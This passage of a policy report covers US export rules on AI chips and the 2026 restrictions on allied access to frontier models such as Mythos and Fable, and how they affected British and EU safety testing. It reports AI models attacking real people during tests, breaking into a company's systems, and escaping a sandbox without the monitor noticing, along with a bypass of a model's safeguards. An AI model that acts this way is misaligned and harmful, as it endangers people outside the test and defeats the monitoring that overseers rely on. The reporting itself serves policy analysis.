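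BIS had given governments good reason to negotiate alone, because it offered larger caps to individual countries in return for their own assurances and offered nothing to the EU as a whole. PISM urged the members left out of the top tier to seek promotion together. If Poland had succeeded alone, Slovakia or Portugal would have had a weaker case and more resentment, partly toward Poland. The US rescinded the rule before any government had to choose between negotiating alone and working with the others.

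Switzerland and Israel would have faced the same cap as Poland, but they had no bloc to negotiate for them. Each could bargain only for itself, and doing so would not have weakened a common position.

### The rescission and the rules that followed

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS promised not to enforce the rule and to write a replacement. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* quotes a Commission spokesperson who welcomed the American admission that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Two weeks before the announcement, however, Anthropic's *Comment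 on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had strongly supported the tiers and asked the administration to strengthen them.

After rescinding the rule, the administration turned to separate deals. That same week it announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the old middle tier. It agreed a trade framework with the EU in July. In a joint statement in August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security requirements with those of the United States. These terms covered the whole EU, so they removed the division between members. The United States later made a supply-chain agreement, Pax Silica, with selected partners.

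Deals of this kind can be less predictable than a published list. After the July agreement, President Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose technology laws "discriminate" against the United States, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country's access had depended, at least officially, on how well it protected the chips. Trump's threat tied access to a dispute over regulation, which the EU could not resolve by improving its customs controls. The threat applied to Germany and France as much as to Poland.

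BIS did not bring back a general ranking of countries. In January 2026 it moved some advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that included identifying certain remote users, Mayer Brown (2026) reported. A draft rule that circulated in the spring would have set requirements by order size, which would have treated Poland and Germany alike. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* described a simplified process for orders of up to 1,000 GB300-class chips to any country, and a requirement that buyers of 200,000 or more invest in American data centres. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the old tiers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

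The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips brought back some sorting by country, but on a much smaller scale. It applies different treatment to five countries, none of them in the EU, so it does not divide the single market. But a buyer's home country still matters. A French operator building in Malaysia, one of the five, may need a licence where its American competitor does not. A resolution of the European Parliament (2026) on AI and trade had already cited the World Trade Organization's rules on non-discrimination and transparency in export restrictions.

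### No known cut in safety cooperation

No safety institute is known to have lost access to a model, cancelled a joint test or withheld a finding because of the AI Diffusion Rule. The European Commission and the Polish government complained about markets, status and planning and asked for talks, but neither publicly threatened to reduce safety work.

This episode is weak evidence that tiers are harmless. The rule's main requirements never applied, so no institute lost any chips, and the rule didn't restrict online access to models. If it had lasted, its control on model weights might have hindered deeper testing that uses the weights themselves. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from top-tier countries from the rules on sharing weights with foreigners, so a Polish engineer on Anthropic's staff could have worked with them, but a Polish government tester visiting for three months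 probably would not have qualified.

The countries with the strongest complaint also had little safety cooperation to withdraw. None of the 17 EU countries in the middle tier had its own seat in the Network, and France was the only EU member that did. To leave in protest, Poland would have had to persuade the EU to leave. Kenya and Singapore were in the middle tier and had seats, and Singapore's institute was still contributing to the Network in 2026, but Singapore had not suffered any actual loss under the rule either.

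Any less obvious decline in relations between allies would be hard to attribute to the chip tiers, because Trump took office a week after the announcement and tariff disputes soon strained US relations with both top-tier and middle-tier allies. Spending on alternatives to US technology is just as hard to attribute to the tiers. CSIS predicted that middle-tier countries might work together to build AI systems less dependent on Washington, or turn to open models. But Poland had announced 1 billion zloty for AI, including a Polish language model, in November 2024, two months before it learned its tier.

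## How did the US restrict allies' access to frontier models in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, the US government discouraged Anthropic from sharing its best hacking model widely, asked developers to show Washington new models first, and then barred foreign nationals from two models for 18 days. Unlike the chip limits of 2025, the June ban took effect, and allied users lost access to models they were already using or expected to get.

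### A restricted model and its first users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company judged a public release too dangerous. It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations restricted models to find and fix flaws. The first users included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts 12 launch partners, all American, and about 40 more American software companies that Anthropic added in consultation with US security agencies.

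At this stage Anthropic, not the US government, decided which foreigners got access. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU institutions demanded access, but only a few countries, including the UK, could run evaluations at first.

The Trump administration was seeking more access to Mythos for itself when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the 50 or so in Glasswing, and the White House objected. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to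 70 companies*. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Anthropic kept negotiating. It gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and they approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. These figures roughly match the 150 or so new members, in more than 15 countries, that Anthropic announced on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). One was to be ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

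### The executive order of 2 June

The same day, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers would give the US government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom they would choose with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified.

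Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before even trusted partners get the model, so if a developer treated the British institute as a trusted partner, British testers could start up to a month after the Americans. Some summaries, including Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before general release. Trump did not mention allied governments in the order.

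He did rule out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. But according to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, had already used one of those tools by then.

### The June directive and the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for hacking help. The US government and UK AISI both helped test those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

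Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of them and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, Herrera and Nolan reported.

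The June directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. According to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, the company needed a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations do not count lawful US residents as foreign persons, although some early reports described the directive as allowing access only to US citizens.

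Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 pm. It was already the next day in London, and Chatham House gives that date for the shutdown.

The two sides disagree about the final hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the administration had acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP). A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it saw Fable's export as a security threat. Both accounts of the timing could be true if the pleading took place on 12 June. Anthropic probably did decline to withdraw the model voluntarily, since it argued publicly that such a narrow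 flaw did not justify a recall.

Reports also differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. He cited a legal ground, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, but gave no facts to support it. Kessler later told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were CAISI's job.

### The partial return and the lifting

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and a list of organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the listed companies and institutions were American. There were more than 100 of them, a source told Reuters, whose report the South China Morning Post published as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared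 to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while the British government's own cyber defenders still needed a licence. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. This makes some sense if the US government trusted its own vetting of users more than Anthropic's safeguards. The restrictions also spread beyond Anthropic that day, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request.

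The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic made no matching promise to allied governments in that announcement.

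Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Although the legal bar no longer applied, partners abroad were still waiting for a decision in which the US government had a say. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the limited return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's account both date it to 26 June.

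On 1 July, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" talks to gain access to Mythos and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Chatham House, by contrast, presumed that the EU had regained access when the controls ended. ENISA may never have used Mythos, since new Glasswing members first had to meet security requirements and the shutdown came only ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion.

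### Who had access at each date

| Date in 2026 | US agencies | US companies | UK | EU bodies | Other allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | NSA and others use or test Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations in Glasswing, mostly US companies | Among the few countries able to evaluate Mythos Preview | Asking for access | Mostly no access |
| 2 June | Offered up to 30 days' early access to future models | More join Glasswing | No place guaranteed under the executive order | ENISA due to get Mythos | New Glasswing members in several countries |
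| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off | Both off | Both off; licence required | Both off; licence required | Both off; licence required |
| 26 June | Approved agencies regain Mythos 5 | Approved companies regain Mythos 5 | Both still off | Both still off | Both still off |
| 1 July | Fable 5 back; Mythos 5 for approved agencies | Fable 5 back; Mythos 5 for approved companies | Fable 5 back; no announced return of Mythos 5 | Fable 5 back; still seeking Mythos | Fable 5 back; Glasswing members await Mythos 5 |

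Anthropic's choices gave Britain an early advantage over other allies, and the directive removed it. The chip rule had put Britain and Poland in different tiers, but in June 2026 British and Polish users had the same legal status, as did users in countries not allied with the United States.

### Tiers that nobody could look up

BIS had published the chip rule's tiers and limits, so a Polish company could look up which limits applied to it. But allied officials could not read Lutnick's first letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June 2026. They also could not consult an official list of approved organisations or find out how capable a model had to be for the NSA to classify it as sensitive.

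RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different access, but it objects that nobody outside the US government can see the criteria or knows how to appeal. RUSI contrasts this with the AI Office's powers, which EU law sets out in public.

Some secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a list of Mythos users would show thieves whom to target. The US can also issue and withdraw letters quickly. Publication doesn't guarantee an explanation either, since the US published Poland's chip tier without explaining it.

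But Washington could have said publicly which capabilities worried it without naming any users. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category for newly controlled items to set a common technical threshold for all developers. Allies would at least have known which models they might lose access to.

### The US government's case

The administration's concern went beyond Amazon's report because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and only the safeguards kept Mythos's hacking skills from Fable's users. The Next Web reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded at 73% of expert-level security exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Once officials learned that one safeguard had failed within days of the launch, they could not be sure the others would work.

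US officials also feared that Mythos would reach China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the flaw and the controls. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, one of the 50 or so late additions to Glasswing was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for considering it linked to China.

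The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. In April, unauthorised users from a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This makes the fear of a leak reasonable, though it does not show that the Chinese government obtained the model. It is harder to see why the controls had to cover every British, Japanese and Canadian user, when Anthropic had already removed the company that worried officials.

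The US government had good reason to secure its own systems first. Stanciuc reports that in a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours, and any government would want to fix such flaws before more people had the tool. Allies benefit from some of this work, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in its software, a ministry in Warsaw can install the fix too. But American companies are unlikely to check software the ministry wrote for itself.

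Scarce computing power is a plausible justification for blocking wider access in April. Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic denied a shortage, but it had a commercial interest in doing so and was considering raising money partly to run Mythos at larger scale. A shortage could justify making allies wait, but not the June directive, which led Anthropic to stop serving both models altogether.

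### The critics' case and the replies

On 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the directive. When SC Media reported on the letter, it had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former security chiefs. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the bypass had only let Fable review code for weaknesses, which defenders do every day, and that other models could do the same, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In their view, the directive took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers used other models.

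Anthropic later supplied evidence for part of this argument. Only one task in Amazon's report went as far as showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, and all eight completed it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The failure of Fable's safeguards had prompted the ban, but Anthropic also reported that the US government's own testers at CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

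Other security experts found weaknesses in the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security company, said that its statements contradicted each other and that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the directive but criticised some signatories for playing down a danger they had previously stressed. Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. That is a good reason to release Fable 5, but it weakens the letter's case for also releasing Mythos 5.

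Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department could treat remote use as an export, given BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing. The department might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of the first model's answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished software, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

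In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had held other developers' models to the same standard and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Mayer Brown found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on rules about military intelligence users in particular countries. A narrower order might have spared allies, but it might also have achieved little. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, and anyone who got round that ban could presumably have got round a narrower order too.

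Critics also expected the directive to discourage cooperation. Chatham House argued that keeping models from foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in an AI-related crisis. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), an unnamed legal expert asked why any developer would volunteer a model for government testing if the result could be a ban. Anthropic nonetheless offered Washington more testing two weeks later, though it had little choice.

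### First reactions from allied governments

The European Commission responded on 14 June that US controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It had made a similar complaint about the chip rule. But this time the US had treated all EU countries alike, so none could hope to negotiate a better tier than its neighbours.

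Three days later, G7 leaders met the heads of the main AI companies at their summit in Évian, France. Amodei sat next to President Macron and urged the group to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. Chatham House mentions attempts at the summit to negotiate a trusted-partner scheme, which would give approved countries assured access. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have discussed future access without challenging the ban already in force. Any ally hoping to join such a scheme also had good reason to avoid a public quarrel.

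NATO's leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Two days before the summit, Stanciuc wrote that he expected access to American models to be discussed informally but barely to feature on the official agenda. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that NATO needed to adapt to threats from AI, but she did not criticise Washington in the remarks Stanciuc quoted. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

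Governments kept working with Washington on other technology. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain agreement, while their citizens were still barred from Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund judged that trust between European and American cyber specialists had stayed strong because of years of joint operations and intelligence sharing. It gave no measure of that trust, but its explanation fits Keohane's argument that working relationships can outlast a political quarrel.

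## Did the restrictions stop allied governments from testing models?

US restrictions kept Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from testing at least one major American model before its release in September 2026, and probably three others. By early November it had tested another unreleased American model. The EU had less access to begin with. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about 100 days for a model Anthropic had offered it, and by then a newer version was out.

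### What Britain tested before September

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. It has written terms with some developers, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

Counts of UK AISI's tests vary. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the institute had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years, a figure that presumably includes many models already on sale. According to The Decoder, the institute had £100 million in public funding and over 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

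UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview in April showed how useful early access could be. The model completed the institute's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That rate matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The institute could not say whether the model would also defeat well-defended systems. It published these results within a week of Anthropic's announcement, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on them.

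In June, UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, then lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched them off. It had access to Mythos 5 again by July, when the model, during a test, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The June directive therefore interrupted British access to Mythos 5 for between 18 days and seven weeks.

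### Mythos 5.1 and the "US first" request

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again reserving Mythos for approved organisations. According to TNW's summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch, but did give access to comparable American organisations. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the new models, names METR, an American non-profit, as an outside tester.

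The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Officials privately feared a protectionist shift among American AI companies, TNW reported. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

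Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within three days, two American companies had launched models, only one of them with a British test. TNW suggested that the Mythos 5.1 case might be a single decision rather than a policy, and that the next launch would show which.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's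 model.

This was a request, not a legal order like the June directive. But that directive had shown companies what the Commerce Department could do, and the head of its export control bureau had since reminded them. Neither company objected, according to Politico reporting relayed in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ.

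The dates are hard to reconcile. The Russian newspaper says that officials made the request in late September and that Anthropic then limited British access to Mythos 5.1. But when the model came out on 1 September, Anthropic's launch announcement already said that only US organisations could use it. Either officials made the request earlier than the press reports suggest, or Anthropic acted before they formally asked. The announcement also said that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access, so the government probably had some influence from the start.

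### The reasons for the request

The White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which seems to contradict the official. The official could still be right if US agencies had finished testing Astra first, since a US-first rule does not by itself prevent British testing afterwards.

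Testing second is a bigger disadvantage when there is little time before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, 47 days before the launch. Suppose a developer allowed 47 days for all government testing and US agencies used 30 of them, the maximum early access in Trump's June executive order. British testers would have 17 days left, or none if the developer allowed only 30 days in total.

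The security argument is stronger for companies and ministries that would use a model widely than for a small team of government testers. A British test would endanger American systems only if someone stole the model or the model acted outside the test. The second risk was real, since Mythos 5 had acted outside a test at UK AISI in July. But the official did not mention that incident, and American testing had similar problems. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during safety tests the same month.

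Politics may also have played a part. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. The newspaper also described Prime Minister Andy Burnham as trying to make Britain a world leader in AI regulation. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer quoted by TNW, instead blamed a dispute over British regulation of online speech. The official gave neither dispute as a reason. If either influenced the request, some of the testing was lost because of British policy on other matters, not American concern about the models.

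### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan confirmed the news in London the next day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for the change and that he credited the recent King Charles summit on AI with bringing together ministers and technology executives. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution makes sense, because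 an informal request had ended Britain's access and nothing he announced would prevent another such request.

UK AISI also published its plans for technical standards on 12 October. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and names its renamed American counterpart as a partner. Both statements would have reassured developers and US officials worried about foreign regulation, whether or not the institute wrote them for that purpose.

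### Did testing resume?

Testing continued, and UK AISI's December report is the best evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is based on the institute's pre-release testing. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain that they had been tracking since May how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), identifies three of the models as GPT-6 Astra, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and a newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose.

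UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before the request became public, so Mythos 5.2 is the more informative case. Anthropic launched it on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of its system card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a section on UK AISI's testing.

UK AISI also had deep access. OpenAI turned off GPT-6 Astra's filters against hacking for the institute's tests before release. The institute also used a version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get, in an experiment where models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not read their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with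 under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

British testers may still have had less time than American ones. METR was already studying Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, while the "US first" request was in force. If UK AISI had to wait until news of the reversal broke on 11 October, it had 29 days before the launch. DERWENT could show that access continued after Mythos 5.2 only if it is an American model, and the code name conceals whether it is.

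Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had expected things to get worse, calling the Mythos 5.1 case "just the start", according to TNW. He also argued that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The tests of Mythos 5.2 are evidence against his first prediction so far, but they provide little evidence about whether Britain can rely on UK AISI in the longer term.

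### What Britain lost

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Published British findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected organisations | Yes | Within a week |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, at least the safeguards | Report on the July incident in August, fuller investigation in October |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected organisations | No | None before release |
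| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | 28 September |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not | None known from before release |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | In the system card and the December report |

Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. The real gap was somewhat longer, because UK AISI would have started its tests before the launch. The request was public for only 17 days before the Telegraph reported its withdrawal.

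It is less certain that Britain lost access to the three models released on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links these models to the request and says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But neither company confirmed this, and UK AISI could have seen an early version of one of the three before the request.

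The institute could still study some of these models after release. Fable 5.1 was on general sale from 1 September, and it is the same model as Mythos 5.1. But Fable's safeguards block many of the biology and hacking requests that a tester would want to try.

UK AISI particularly wanted early access to Mythos 5.1 because Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's tests in July, and the institute needed to know whether the successor would do the same. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. UK AISI released its full investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, more than seven weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out.

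No one can know what British testers would have found in Mythos 5.1, but their timing with GPT-6 Astra suggests they might have published something in late September. Twenty-five days after that model's release, they reported that it attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

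UK AISI itself decided not to do some of the missing work. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests to improve security, and it could not resume most evaluation work until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if it had had access to Mythos 5.1 in August, it could not have run those tests. It could instead have used its method for GPT-6 Astra, in which other AI models simulate the whole scenario so that no action reaches the real world.

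Allied governments could still test open-weight models without American permission, because anyone can download them. UK AISI found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests show Britain what many attackers can already use, but not what an American developer is about to release.

The United States may also have missed out on findings that its developers could have used before release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, the request gave CAISI priority and shut out the government tester with more capacity.

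### The EU's legal power and late access

The EU's AI Office has the legal power that UK AISI lacks. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check a company's compliance when the company's documents don't settle the question. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the act, the Commission's power to fine companies that refuse was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

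This power did not get the EU an early look at Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, told Politico that its binding obligations did not apply because Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market. The obligations might still have applied, because EU guidelines treat a company's internal use of a model as a market release if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects people's rights there. In April the Commission was still working out what EU law implied.

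The EU's legal position improved when Fable 5 went on sale, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. But the EU's power to insist on access depends on a market release, so it usually comes too late for pre-release testing. Britain can see a model weeks before release but has no remedy if the developer refuses.

National agencies in the EU did no better in April. Politico spoke to officials at eight of them, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI learned something about how the model worked from those talks, but it could not test the model directly.

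ENISA made more progress, though the June directive came only ten days after Anthropic offered the agency Mythos. TNW reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around 10 September, after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in European systems, but the model had already been out for three months, so testing could not influence its launch.

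### Why the EU waited longer

US policy explains the EU's loss in June but not its exclusion in April. Anthropic itself chose the first testers of Mythos Preview, and it chose Britain. US officials do not seem to have objected to the EU as such, since they later approved a list that included many foreign organisations, and an offer to ENISA followed. After the directive ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government which partners could have Mythos 5. Those talks may explain much of ENISA's wait over the summer.

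The Decoder mainly blames weak technical capacity. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in autumn 2025 key leadership posts were vacant, hiring took months, and rigid pay scales put off people from the private sector. UK AISI could pay above normal government rates and had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer that shares a dangerous model wants useful findings in return and needs to trust the tester to keep the model secure. Weak capacity therefore explains April well, but not why UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1, since the institute did not suddenly become less skilled between April and September.

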